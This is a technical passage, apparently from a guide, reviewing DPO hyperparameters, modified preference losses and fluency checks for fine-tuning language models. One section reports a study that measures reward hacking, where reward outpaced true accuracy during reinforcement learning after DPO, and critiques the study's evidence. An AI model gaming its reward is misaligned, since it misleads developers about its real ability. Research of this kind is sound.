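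Castricato and colleagues show that a model can still learn the intended behaviour with a larger β. They made each chosen answer by rewriting the rejected one to remove the forbidden topic, and the model learned to avoid such topics with β = 0.5. They also discarded pairs in which the rewritten answer still mentioned the topic. Such checks matter most for near-identical pairs, because the whole training signal comes from the few tokens that differ.

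### Summed or averaged log-probabilities

Some variants of DPO average an answer's token log-probabilities instead of adding them up, which changes the margin to

margin = β · ( log-ratio of y⁺ / n⁺ − log-ratio of y⁻ / n⁻ )

where n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected answers. Values of β do not carry over from one version to the other. If both answers have 200 tokens, β = 0.1 with sums gives the same margin as β = 20 with averages.

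A developer who uses β = 0.1 with averaged log-probabilities would need a difference of 29 nats per token to reach a margin of 2.94. Training would damage the model's text long before then, and the weight on each pair would hardly have fallen. With β = 20 and summed log-probabilities, a difference of 0.15 nats gives the same margin, so training slows down almost at once.

Averaging log-probabilities over tokens removes one way for the margin to grow through length alone. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.1 nats, and the chosen answer has 300 tokens while the rejected one has 200. Summing would widen the gap by 10 nats even though the model has not learned to tell the answers apart, whereas averaging would leave the gap at zero.

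However, the averaged version no longer follows from the RLHF objective, whose KL penalty uses the probability of the whole response. It may also fail to prevent over-optimisation, as the length correction did in the Pythia summarisation runs. If a developer keeps the sums, it is worth checking whether the chosen answers are systematically longer than the rejected ones. They often are when an AI model labels the pairs, because judges such as GPT-4 tend to favour longer answers, as Lambert notes.

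### Learning rate

DPO needs a low learning rate. According to Lambert, DPO became popular only after developers discovered how low the rate had to be. For full fine-tuning, 5 × 10^−7 is a common choice. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses this rate in what it calls a standard setup, and Roitman recommends it for stability. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) varies the DPO learning rate and β together. For the supervised fine-tuning before DPO, it uses 3 × 10^−5, which is 60 times the common DPO rate.

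| Source | β | Peak learning rate | Passes | Pairs per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What Matters in Data for DPO?* | 0.1 | 5 × 10^−7 | 2 | 32 |
| Roitman | 0.1 | 5 × 10^−7 | 1 | 16 |
| Fu and Xue | 0.1 | 5 × 10^−7 | 1 per round of new data | 8 |
| *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* | varied | varied | 1 | 128 |

The last column matters when copying a learning rate. AdamW changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so how far the parameters can move depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. One pass through 100,000 pairs takes 12,500 steps with 8 pairs per step, but about 780 with 128. At the same learning rate, the first run could move the parameters up to 16 times as far, so the KL divergence at the end of the pass may differ greatly between the two runs even if every other setting is the same.

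All four recipes gradually raise the learning rate at the start or lower it towards the end, and most do both. The rate often rises over the first 10 per cent of the steps and then decays.

There is little controlled evidence on the learning rate. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) tested several learning rates and values of β on a task where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. The lowest rate, 5 × 10^−6, and a β of 0.2 each did slightly better than the alternatives. The test scored only whether the model's answer was right, so it could not detect a loss of fluency.

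LoRA usually takes a higher learning rate because it trains far fewer parameters. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula in which the rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trainable parameters, giving 2 × 10^−4 for ten million parameters and 10^−4 for 40 million. Roitman's example uses LoRA with a rate of 5 × 10^−7, which is 400 times lower than the formula's rate for ten million. Because these rates differ so much, it makes sense for a developer using LoRA to test several and measure the KL divergence of each run to see how far the model has moved from the reference model.

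### Number of passes

DPO is usually run for one pass because, according to Roitman, it overfits quickly. Castricato and colleagues trained OpenHermes-7B at β = 0.5 for up to three passes. The model avoided the forbidden topic in 65.6 per cent of validation cases before DPO, and in 80.2, 81.2 and 82.8 per cent after one, two and three passes. The first pass added 14.6 percentage points, and the next two added 2.6 in total.

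They suggest that the high β may explain why the later passes added so little. This fits the arithmetic, since at β = 0.5 the weight on a pair falls to 0.05 once its gap reaches 5.9 nats. A smaller β would let later passes change the model more, which could improve or harm it.

They settled on one pass, partly to preserve the model's general abilities. They read samples from the finished models and found the text coherent and fluent, and scores on a standard chat test changed little. Two extra passes improved topic avoidance slightly, but the pass-by-pass figures measure only topic avoidance, so they don't show whether those passes harmed the writing.

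Even one pass can be too many, as it was in the Pythia summarisation runs with a small β, so it is sensible to save and test several checkpoints within the first pass. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* tests a checkpoint every 48 steps in runs of about 469 steps, or roughly ten per pass.

A target for training accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop training. Paech and colleagues stopped their main runs when the model preferred the chosen token in 85 per cent of pairs. When they tested different targets, the DPO-trained model's writing quality fell sharply once accuracy passed 40 per cent. That figure looks low because the model strongly preferred the rejected tokens before training, so it should not be applied to ordinary preference data.

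Further training can lower the win rate even when the data is fresh. Fu and Xue trained Llama-3.2-3B for three rounds of one pass each. After each round, the current model became the reference for the next round and wrote new answers, which a reward model ranked. They also swapped 10 per cent of the labels to imitate noise. The win rate peaked in the second round and fell in the third.

Replacing the reference model each round may have contributed. The loss then uses log-ratios against the latest model instead of the original, and errors from one round carry into the next. Developers who train in rounds should also measure each new model's KL divergence from the original.

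### The reference model

The reference model should be the exact model that DPO starts from, so that all log-ratios begin at zero. Supervised fine-tuning usually comes before DPO. For example, Fu and Xue first fine-tuned on 10,000 chosen answers, at ten times the learning rate they later used for DPO.

Fine-tuning on the chosen answers before preference training makes them more probable, so DPO doesn't need to move the model as far towards them. If the rejected answers are unlike anything the model writes, a developer can fine-tune on them too, as Ren and Sutherland did to reduce squeezing.

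Fine-tuning before DPO should stop before the model's predictions become too peaked, because peaked predictions strengthen squeezing. Developers can also skip this step by starting from a model that others have already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Castricato and colleagues did this because training a model to imitate their own specialised conversations would have taught it unwanted habits.

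When DPO trains a model with LoRA, the software can save memory by switching off the added matrices to compute the reference probabilities. If supervised fine-tuning trained those same matrices, switching them off also removes its effect, and the reference becomes the model from before fine-tuning. Merging the fine-tuned matrices into the model before DPO avoids this problem.

### Where the pairs come from

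Lambert considers the starting model and the data far more important than the choice between DPO and its variants. Views on the best data have changed. Tülu 3, an open recipe from November 2024, included answers from the model being trained alongside answers from other models, so that DPO would adjust the probabilities of text the model itself produces.

Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both open models from 2025, were trained on pairs with chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and rejected answers from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. Their developers settled on this pairing independently. The idea, known as delta learning, is that a clear difference in quality within each pair matters more than which models wrote the answers.

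These models show that DPO can work well on pairs written entirely by other models. We cannot tell from them which kind of data is less likely to cause collapse, because the recipes differ in many other ways. Squeezing is a reason to avoid off-policy rejected answers, but in Yan and colleagues' mathematics experiments, on-policy pairs worked better only for the smaller model.

On-policy data also has a weakness that delta learning avoids. Two answers sampled from the same model are often similar in quality and content, like the pairs of refusals that backfired for Razin and colleagues. A reasonable compromise is to include some on-policy answers but keep only pairs with a clear difference in quality. The developer can then use the CHES score to remove pairs whose answers the model represents too similarly.

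### When reinforcement learning follows DPO

Some developers use DPO to prepare a model for reinforcement learning and may choose a large β to give it a cautious starting point. Sahoo and colleagues found that this can backfire. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at β = 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38, then used reinforcement learning to train each model on school mathematics problems, with the average score of three small reward models as the reward.

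To measure reward hacking, they scaled each model's reward and true accuracy by their starting values, then added up the amount by which reward exceeded accuracy over the run. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, so hacking was worst in the model trained with the largest β.

They argue that a large β narrows the range of answers a model gives, which leaves reinforcement learning fewer ways to make real improvements. Their measurements offer little support for this. The entropy of the models' predictions after DPO was between 0.81 and 0.82 at all three values of β, and the model with the largest β gained entropy during reinforcement learning. Their proof also shows that the entropy of the ideal policy rises with β, which contradicts the claim it is meant to support.

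The experiment does not isolate the effect of DPO, either, because the penalty on divergence during reinforcement learning also grew with β, so the runs differed in both stages. With only three values of β, the totals would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The result is a good reason to test a large β before relying on it, but it provides little evidence about the usual value of 0.1, which is below the range tested.

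### Starting values

The values below are for a first run, which should be followed by measurements of KL divergence and quality on the developer's own model.

| Choice | Starting value | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| β, full answers with summed log-probabilities | 0.1; try 0.3 and 0.5 if the model drifts too far | Common in recent recipes; a larger β normally reduces drift under AdamW |
| β, answers that differ in a few tokens | 0.5 to 1.0 | Little loss of quality at 1.0 in the test by Paech and colleagues; successful training at 0.5 by Castricato and colleagues |
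| β, averaged log-probabilities | The summed value times the typical answer length in tokens | Gives about the same margin when the answers have similar lengths |
| Learning rate, full fine-tuning | 5 × 10^−7, with a gradual rise and decay | Common in recent recipes, though few controlled comparisons exist |
| Learning rate, LoRA | Several values between 5 × 10^−7 and 2 × 10^−4 | The range used by Sahoo and colleagues; the best value depends on the number of trainable parameters |
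| Passes | One, with about ten checkpoints | Later passes added little at β = 0.5; quality can peak within the first pass |
| Reference | The fine-tuned model from which DPO starts | Log-ratios begin at zero, and the chosen answers are already fairly probable |
| Pairs | A clear difference in quality, with some answers from the model itself | Combines the reasoning behind Olmo 3 and Tülu 3; avoids pairs that are too similar |

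## Changing the loss to limit the drift

The settings of a DPO run control how far and how fast the model moves, but the loss still doesn't change when the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers fall by the same amount. Some modified losses penalise such a fall, others stop the gap between the two log-probabilities from growing, and a few do both.

If ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, the DPO loss on a pair is −log σ( β(ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻) ). Gradient descent on this loss pushes ℓ⁺ up and ℓ⁻ down with equal strength, β times the weight σ(−margin). The remedies change one or both of these pushes.

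### A finite target for the gap

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO (identity preference optimisation) to remove DPO's infinite optimal margin. It replaces the logistic loss with a squared error:

loss = ( ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻ − 1/(2τ) )²

τ is the strength of the KL penalty, so it corresponds to β in DPO. The objective behind IPO maximises the probability that a judge prefers the policy's response to one from the model that generated the data, minus τ times the KL divergence. A probability cannot exceed one, whereas the log-odds that DPO fits can be infinite.

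The target of 1/(2τ) comes from using every pair in both orders. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the gap should be fitted to 1/τ in the labelled order and to zero in the reversed order. The average of the two squared errors is

½ · [ (ρ − 1/τ)² + ρ² ] = ( ρ − 1/(2τ) )² + a constant

where ρ is the gap. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5 nats, and at τ = 0.01 it is 50.

The gradient with respect to the gap ρ is 2(ρ − 1/(2τ)), so it shrinks as the gap approaches the target of 1/(2τ) and changes sign beyond it. Disagreement between raters lowers the target. If 80 per cent of raters prefer one answer, the best gap at τ = 0.1 is 3 nats, compared with 5 when all raters agree.

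τ also keeps its influence when the labels are unanimous. With two responses that are equally likely under the reference, IPO's optimum gives the preferred one a probability of σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.1. DPO's optimum gives it a probability of 1 at any β.

A developer should not reuse the value of β for τ. DPO at β = 0.1 needs a gap of 29 nats to reach a modelled preference of 0.95, while IPO's target gap at τ = 0.1 is 5 nats. A target of 29 nats would need a τ of about 0.017. IPO's target is also the same for every pair, whether the answers differ in two tokens or two hundred.

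Like DPO, IPO does not penalise an equal fall in the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, which helps explain why it could still over-optimise in the Pythia summarisation runs.

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, close this gap by giving each answer its own target:

loss = −log σ( ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻ ) + ( ℓ⁺ − 1/(2β) )² + ( ℓ⁻ + 1/(2β) )²

At β = 0.1, the targets are +5 nats for the chosen answer and −5 for the rejected one. The squared terms dominate the gradient, contributing a magnitude of 10 for each answer at the start of training, compared with 0.5 from the logistic term. If both answers reach their targets and then each fall by 10 nats, the loss rises by 200.

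Cal-DPO's target for the chosen answer is often too high to reach. Suppose half of the reference model's answers are good and half are bad. A policy that writes only good answers can at most double their probability, so their log-ratio averages no more than 0.69 nats. With rewards of ½ and −½ and β = 0.1, the RLHF optimum has log-ratios of +0.69 and −9.31, while Cal-DPO's targets are +5 and −5. The 10-nat gap is correct, but both targets are 4.31 nats too high because they leave out the normalising constant Z(x). A model can raise the log-probability of particular training answers by 5 nats if it memorises them, but it cannot do this for good answers in general. Cal-DPO is therefore better understood as steadily pushing up the probability of the chosen answer than as calibrating the model to true rewards.

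That pull appears to help with mathematics. Xiao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DPO reduced the score from 28.1 to 21.8 per cent and IPO reduced it to 27.1, but Cal-DPO raised it to 34.9. The researchers suggest that the likelihood of the chosen answer matters more in mathematics because that answer is usually the correct one.

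Cal-DPO adds no new coefficient and needs only one extra line of code, but β still has to be chosen well. A large β sets the targets close to zero, which holds the policy near the reference. Xiao and colleagues found that performance suffered when β was too large.

### Support for the chosen answer

A simpler way to protect the chosen answer is to add its negative log-likelihood to the loss:

loss = −log σ( β(ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻) ) − λ · log π(y⁺|x)

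The extra term is the usual supervised fine-tuning loss, and λ sets its strength. According to *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024), Llama 3.1 and Nemotron-4, two families of open models from 2024, were trained with such a term. It was meant to keep the desired formatting and stop chosen answers from losing probability.

The term pushes the chosen answer up with a constant strength λ, while DPO's push weakens as the margin grows. At β = 0.1, the DPO push falls from 0.05 at a margin of zero to 0.00067 at a margin of 5. A λ of 0.01 is therefore a fifth as strong as the DPO push at first but 15 times as strong at a margin of 5, when training is mostly imitation of the chosen answers.

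Raising the log-likelihood of the chosen answer can also raise that of the rejected one. In the earlier example of gradient entanglement, the two gradients had lengths 2 and 3 and an inner product of 4.8. With β = 0.1, λ = 0.01 is just enough to stop the chosen answer's log-likelihood from falling at the start. But the likelihood term alone raises the rejected answer's log-likelihood by 4.8 units for every 4 it adds to the chosen answer's, so it slightly slows the growth of the gap between them.

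DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, acts only when the chosen answer has fallen below its reference probability:

loss = −log σ( β[ ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻ − λ · max(0, −ℓ⁺) ] )

While ℓ⁺ is negative, DPO-Positive pushes on the chosen answer 1 + λ times as hard as on the rejected one. Once ℓ⁺ is positive, its loss is the same as DPO's. The earlier harmless and wrecked runs both had a gap of 50 nats, but in the wrecked run the chosen answer fell by 10 nats. With λ = 5, DPO-Positive subtracts 50 nats from the gap in the wrecked run and nothing in the harmless one. This brings the wrecked run's margin to zero, so training pushes on the pair at full weight again.

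The penalty sits inside the logistic function, so a large enough fall in the rejected answer's log-probability can still outweigh it. If ℓ⁻ fell from −60 to −110 in the wrecked run, the loss would be as low as in the harmless run, even though the chosen answer would be no more likely.

Xiao and colleagues compared several of these losses on Pythia-2.8B, with GPT-4 as the judge. Each figure below is the mean of two win rates, one against the fine-tuned starting model and one against the chosen answers in the dataset.

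| Loss | Reddit summaries | Anthropic-HH dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 64.4% | 64.3% |
| IPO | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| DPO with likelihood term | 62.3% | 60.3% |
| DPO-Positive | 65.9% | 63.3% |
| Cal-DPO | 67.5% | 69.1% |

Adding the likelihood term reduced the win rate on both tasks, and DPO-Positive gave mixed results. Cal-DPO did best, but it is the method the researchers were proposing. The losses may also have left the models at different KL divergences, so the table does not show which loss gives the highest win rate at a given divergence.

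The same researchers trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and measured the reviews' fluency by their perplexity under GPT-2, where a lower value means more predictable text. DPO scored 34.2, DPO with the likelihood term 34.1, DPO-Positive 35.6 and Cal-DPO 32.3. The starting model scored 35.5, so none of these runs came near collapse, and they provide little evidence about which loss would prevent it.

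### How high should the chosen likelihood be?

Shi and colleagues tested whether a high likelihood of the chosen answers makes a better model. They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, and tried six values of each loss's main coefficient. They then used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other chat models.

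Win rates were highest when the likelihood of chosen answers was moderate. A curve with a peak fitted this relationship with about 25 per cent less error than a straight line. Combining a high likelihood for chosen answers with a low likelihood for rejected ones did not give the best results.

They then added the likelihood term to DPO at three values of β and four of λ. The win rate barely changed when the term had little effect on the likelihood of chosen answers. The term is therefore a way to adjust that likelihood, but more of it is not always better because it could raise the likelihood too far.

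These runs used learning rates of 5 × 10^−6 and 10^−5, ten to twenty times the common DPO rate, so the models probably drifted further than in a standard run. The best likelihood in nats per token may differ for other models. The peak fits the earlier observation that a healthy run can lower the likelihood of chosen answers, since a term that keeps the likelihood of every chosen answer high does so even for mediocre ones.

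The results on mathematics can be reconciled with this. Shi and colleagues also tested factual recall on two sets of trivia questions, and models with higher chosen likelihoods scored better. Models with lower likelihoods wrote more varied text, which seems to have helped with open-ended prompts up to a point. A larger λ therefore suits tasks where the chosen answer is close to the only right one. For general chat, a small λ is safer, and the developer should choose it by the quality of generated answers.

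### A weaker push on the rejected answer

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected answer's log-ratio by a factor f slightly below one:

loss = −log σ( β( ℓ⁺ − f · ℓ⁻ ) )

The gradient on the rejected answer's log-probability is then f times the size of the gradient on the chosen answer's. If both log-probabilities fall by 10 nats, the margin now falls by 10β(1 − f), so the loss rises a little.

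The entanglement example shows the trade-off. The table gives the effect of one small step, in units that combine the learning rate, β and the weight on the pair.

| f | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.80 | −4.20 | +3.40 |
| 0.95 | −0.56 | −3.75 | +3.19 |
| 0.80 | +0.16 | −2.40 | +2.56 |

The chosen answer becomes more likely only if f is below 0.83, and the gap then grows about a quarter more slowly. Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a single small step: the benefit to the chosen answer and the harm to the pair's ranking are both proportional to 1 − f. When they measured gradients in a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B on UltraFeedback, the inner product was positive for 71 per cent of pairs, so a smaller f would help the chosen answer in most pairs.

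DPO learns nothing from a pair whose two answers are identical, because the gap between them is always zero and so there is no gradient. Yang and colleagues found such a pair in UltraFeedback, where both answers were "Female." In DPO-Shift, when f is below one, the upward push on the chosen answer is stronger than the downward push on the rejected one, so training raises the probability of the shared answer. DPO-Shift therefore also acts as a mild likelihood term.

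Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B were trained for one pass over UltraFeedback and scored on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions whose answers GPT-4o marked out of ten.

| f | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 0.90 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.80 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.50 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| Rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

An f of 0.5 clearly lowers benchmark scores, but the differences between 0.8 and 1 are small and inconsistent. Likelihood changed much more. On held-out chosen answers, a model trained with f = 0.95 had a perplexity of 4.5, compared with 19.0 for the DPO model. The DPO model therefore gave each token about a quarter of the probability that the f = 0.95 model did, on a geometric average. Yang and colleagues also noticed that the DPO model wrote longer and less meaningful answers.

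Setting f above 1 can make a model unusable. Llama 3-8B soon produced unreadable text at f = 1.05. At that value, lowering the probability of both answers can raise the margin, so training can reduce the loss by making all the text in the data less probable. A failure this close to f = 1, the value ordinary DPO uses, suggests that ordinary DPO has little protection against the same problem.

DPO-Shift uses one factor for all pairs, but squeezing is worst when the rejected answer is already unlikely. Gate-DPO, the method that *Gradient-Gated DPO* proposes, calculates a separate factor g for each pair:

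loss = −log σ( β( ℓ⁺ − g · ℓ⁻ ) ), with g = σ( 50 · (s − 0.10) )

Here s is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy gives to the rejected answer's tokens. The software treats g as a constant when it computes the gradient. At s = 0.3, g is almost exactly 1, so the loss is almost the same as DPO's. The factor g falls to 0.5 at s = 0.10 and to 0.08 at s = 0.05.

Another version sets s to the tenth percentile of the token probabilities and the threshold to 0.005. It can detect a few very unlikely tokens in an otherwise ordinary answer. But its factor never falls below σ(−0.25) ≈ 0.44, so it weakens the push on the rejected answer by at most about 56% relative to the push on the chosen one.

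The gate also keeps the margin small, so the weight on the pair fades more slowly. Suppose β = 0.1, ℓ⁺ = 0 and ℓ⁻ = −50. The DPO margin is 5 and the weight is 0.0067. With g = 0.1, the margin is 0.5 and the weight is 0.38, so the push on the chosen answer is 56 times as strong as in DPO. The push on the rejected answer is also 5.6 times as strong as in DPO, so at large margins the gate's protection comes from pushing the chosen answer ten times as hard as the rejected one.

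### A comparison on Pythia-410M

*Gradient-Gated DPO* compared the other losses with DPO in the Pythia-410M test described earlier, with five passes, β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10^−7 for each. The figures are changes in average log-probability, in nats, from the fine-tuned starting model.

| Loss | Chosen | Rejected | Gap | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −26.4 | 14.5 | −27.6 |
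| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | −25.4 | 14.8 | −25.1 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −9.4 | 8.5 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −6.7 | 7.8 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO, mean probability | +1.2 | −7.3 | 8.5 | −1.4 |
| Gate-DPO, tenth percentile | +1.3 | −7.6 | 8.9 | −3.9 |

Part of the improvement comes from changing the model less. Every loss that protected the chosen answers also produced a much smaller gap than DPO, and a DPO run that stopped at a gap of 8.5 nats would have done less damage too. But the size of the gap does not explain the whole difference. IPO and the first version of Gate-DPO both reached a gap of 8.48 nats, yet unrelated text lost more than five times as much log-probability under IPO as under Gate-DPO.

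Neither method met its target exactly. IPO's target gap at this β was 5 nats, and the measured gap was 8.5. Under Cal-DPO, the log-probability of the chosen answers rose by 1 nat instead of 5. These measurements used a separate set of answers, while the targets apply only to the training pairs.

DPO-Shift had little effect in this table's experiment, although it greatly increased the likelihood of chosen answers for Llama 3-8B in another. The two experiments differ in model, data and number of training passes, so the table is weak evidence against DPO-Shift. Gate-DPO gave more consistent results. Chosen answers gained probability in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets, including two 7-billion-parameter models, though LLaMA-7B on Anthropic-HH had almost no drift to correct.

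Gating can also be combined with other losses. Adding it to Cal-DPO raised the gain in chosen log-probability from 1.0 to about 1.6 nats and reduced the loss on unrelated text. Gating adds less than 5 per cent to training time. The choice of threshold matters, because in tests on Pythia-410M the version based on mean probability protected chosen answers only at thresholds of 0.05 or more.

The paper used GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 to compare answers from models trained with and without the gate, because log-probabilities do not measure text quality. For each of 30 UltraFeedback prompts, the judge chose the answer closer in meaning to a reference answer. The tests covered four losses and both versions of the gate, on Pythia-410M and also on LLaMA-7B, since a 410-million-parameter model is far smaller than those most developers train. The gated model's win rate ranged from 52.0 to 68.7 per cent across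 the 32 comparisons.

This is weak evidence. With 30 prompts, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and the 32 comparisons share the same prompts. The figures of 52.0 and 68.7 per cent also do not fit the design described, because two runs of 30 two-way judgements can only give multiples of 1.67 per cent. Each gated model was compared only with its own ungated version, so the results do not show how Gate-DPO compares with IPO or Cal-DPO. A judge that scores closeness in meaning can also rate a repetitive answer on the right topic above a fluent one on the wrong topic.

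### A stronger or adaptive anchor

The remaining methods change how the loss ties the policy to its reference. Chi-squared preference optimisation, the remedy that Huang and colleagues derived from their coverage argument, replaces each log-ratio ℓ with ℓ + e^ℓ:

loss = −log σ( β[ ( ℓ⁺ + e^(ℓ⁺) ) − ( ℓ⁻ + e^(ℓ⁻) ) ] )

The full method also limits the size of the term inside σ. The exponential multiplies the margin's gradient with respect to an answer's log-probability by 1 + e^ℓ, so the margin grows very quickly once an answer becomes more likely than under the reference. At β = 0.1, DPO reaches a modelled preference of 0.95 when the chosen answer's log-probability rises 29 nats above the reference and the rejected answer's does not change. The chi-squared version reaches it after 3.3 nats, and training on the pair then slows down.

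When an answer loses probability, e^ℓ is close to zero and the loss behaves like DPO's. The margin is 5.0 in the wrecked run and 5.1 in the harmless run. The change therefore limits large increases in the probability of answers in the data, but on its own it does little to stop the probabilities of both answers from falling. Its theoretical guarantee also assumes that implicit rewards stay bounded, which excludes extreme falls.

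ε-DPO, from Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, adjusts β for each pair. At each step it estimates how well the model would separate the two answers if training had used a slightly smaller or larger β. Training separate models to find out would be impractical, so the method combines the logits f_π of the policy and f_ref of the reference:

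- for a smaller value, β/(1 + ε), the logits are (1 + ε) · f_π − ε · f_ref
- for a larger value, β/(1 − ε), the logits are (1 − ε) · f_π + ε · f_ref

The smaller β corresponds to moving the model a little further in the direction training has already taken it. If the smaller β widens the difference between the answers' log-probabilities and the larger β narrows it, the pair gets the smaller β. If the smaller β narrows the difference and the larger β widens it, the pair gets the larger β. Otherwise, β stays the same. The average β over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step. DPO already computes both models' logits, so the method needs no extra passes through them.

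Lee and colleagues found that ε-DPO beat DPO and most of its variants on three chat benchmarks after training on UltraFeedback. On Anthropic-HH, with Gemma 2 2B, ε-DPO also gave a better trade-off between KL divergence and win rate than TR-DPO, which updates the reference model.

ε-DPO is not mainly a safeguard against drift, because it can loosen the anchor as well as tighten it. If ε were 0.01 and every pair called for a smaller β at every step, β would shrink by a factor of about 145 in 500 steps. The test also looks only at the training pairs, and a wider separation there does not show that the model writes well. A developer who uses it should log β and set a lower limit.

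Gorbatovski and colleagues proposed TR-DPO in 2024 to reduce over-optimisation. It periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. Each replacement resets all log-ratios to zero and the weight on each pair to 0.5, so training can continue on pairs where it had almost stopped. However, Lee and colleagues point out that updating the reference on a fixed schedule can add KL divergence without bringing any improvement.

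Updating the reference also hides the total drift, as in training by rounds. If the gap on a pair grows by 10 nats before each of three updates, it grows by 30 nats in total, but at β = 0.1 the logged margin never exceeds 1 because it is measured against the latest reference. The developer has to recompute the reference log-probabilities after every update instead of storing them once. TR-DPO suits a run that has stalled while its outputs are still good.

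### Matching the remedy to the cause

None of these losses includes text that the policy generates. When the data cover too little of what the model might write, the most direct remedy is still the KL penalty that Song and colleagues tested, which is computed on fresh samples from the model. This slows training because the model has to generate answers as it trains.

The other remedies work on the training pairs, so the choice depends on what is going wrong with those pairs. Whichever loss a developer picks, they must retune its coefficient, and a fair comparison with DPO requires equal KL divergence.

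| Cause | Remedy to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous labels and many passes keep widening the gap | IPO | Both answers can still fall together |
| Similar answers drag each other down | DPO-Shift with f from 0.8 to 0.95, or DPO-Positive | Slower separation of the pair; mixed results in judged tests |
| Rejected answers are already very unlikely | Gate-DPO, or fine-tuning on rejected answers before DPO | Little evidence on text quality |
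| The chosen answer is close to the only right one, as in mathematics | Cal-DPO, or a small likelihood term | Too much support can hurt open-ended writing |
| A few answers in the data gain far too much probability | Chi-squared preference optimisation | Does little when both answers fall |
| The model drifts into text that no pair contains | KL penalty on fresh samples | Cost of generating text during training |

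## Testing generated text for lost fluency

The modified losses are computed on the training pairs, but users see only the text the model generates, so a developer has to generate text and check its fluency. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) defines fluency as the quality that makes text natural, grammatical and easy to read, whether or not it is accurate.

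High ranking accuracy does not show that a model still generates fluent text. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B in *ECHO* with a loss that ranks lists of four answers. The model put the best answer first in 99.5 per cent of unseen lists, but 96 per cent of the samples it generated were degenerate, and nearly all of them repeated the token "textt".

### Forms of damage

The best-known form of lost fluency is the loop, in which a model may repeat a token, a phrase or a whole sentence. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes an over-trained model that gives its answer and then repeats a sentence until it reaches the length limit, in one case 113 times. Loops rarely end by themselves because, as *DharmaOCR* (2026) describes, each repetition makes the next one more probable. They occur alongside an over-peaked distribution, in which one token has nearly all the probability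 at each step.

That token can be one the model almost never wrote before training. In the runs of Li and colleagues, it typically started 17 to 39 nats below the most likely token. The squeezing effect cannot explain this, because it favours tokens that are already likely. They found that training had shifted the model's hidden embeddings by nearly the same vector at every position. The shift lowered the scores of chosen and rejected answers almost equally, so the loss barely penalised it, but it raised the logit of one token everywhere. Cancelling half of the shift's effect on the logits during generation cut degenerate answers from 100 per cent to zero on 60 test prompts.

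Milder damage leaves each sentence grammatical. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026), a model trained with several rounds of DPO gave advice in strings of short, similar sentences: "You aren't the storm. You're the shore. You're not broken." Such stock phrases show that the model's style has narrowed, but not necessarily that its next-token distribution is over-peaked. In related runs, the range of plausible next tokens widened at first as the models adopted the style, and it narrowed sharply only in the runs that lost coherence.

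When a model's next-token distribution is too flat, thousands of unlikely tokens each gain a little probability, and sampling then picks irrelevant words. Li and colleagues saw this in models trained with SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and averages log-probabilities over tokens. Some of these models wrote strings of unrelated words.

A model can switch between languages when its distribution is either over-peaked or over-flat. In *ECHO*, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed onto a fragment of East Asian script and OLMo-2-7B onto "contador", Spanish for "counter". Both are cases of an over-peaked distribution. An over-flat distribution would scatter foreign words through an answer.

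Answers can grow longer and stay coherent, since a longer answer may simply give more reasons. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, standard DPO shortened answers to about 15 words, while the paper's own variant produced answers of about 200 words at its best checkpoint and 382 at its last. On one question about a story, the variant recalled the relevant events and chose the right option, while the standard DPO model gave only a wrong answer. But between 3 and 14 per cent of the variant's answers ran past 1,000 words, and the paper attributes the extreme lengths to loops.

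### Counting repetition

The simplest test counts repeated n-grams, which are runs of n words. A repeated-bigram score is the share of adjacent word pairs that have already appeared in the same text. A ten-word text has nine such pairs. In "the sea was calm and the boats lay quite still", all nine are different, so the score is zero. In "the sea is flat and the sea is flat and", four of the nine are repeats, so the score is 4/9, or 44 per cent.

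A repetition count cannot detect random words. A sentence shuffled into "quite the boats calm still sea lay and was the" still scores zero. The count can also miss loops that vary their wording. In *ECHO*, a repetition count flagged none of the samples from Gemma-2-9B, but 11 of the 12 saved samples cycled through forms of the word "crash". Reducing words to their stems before counting would catch this.

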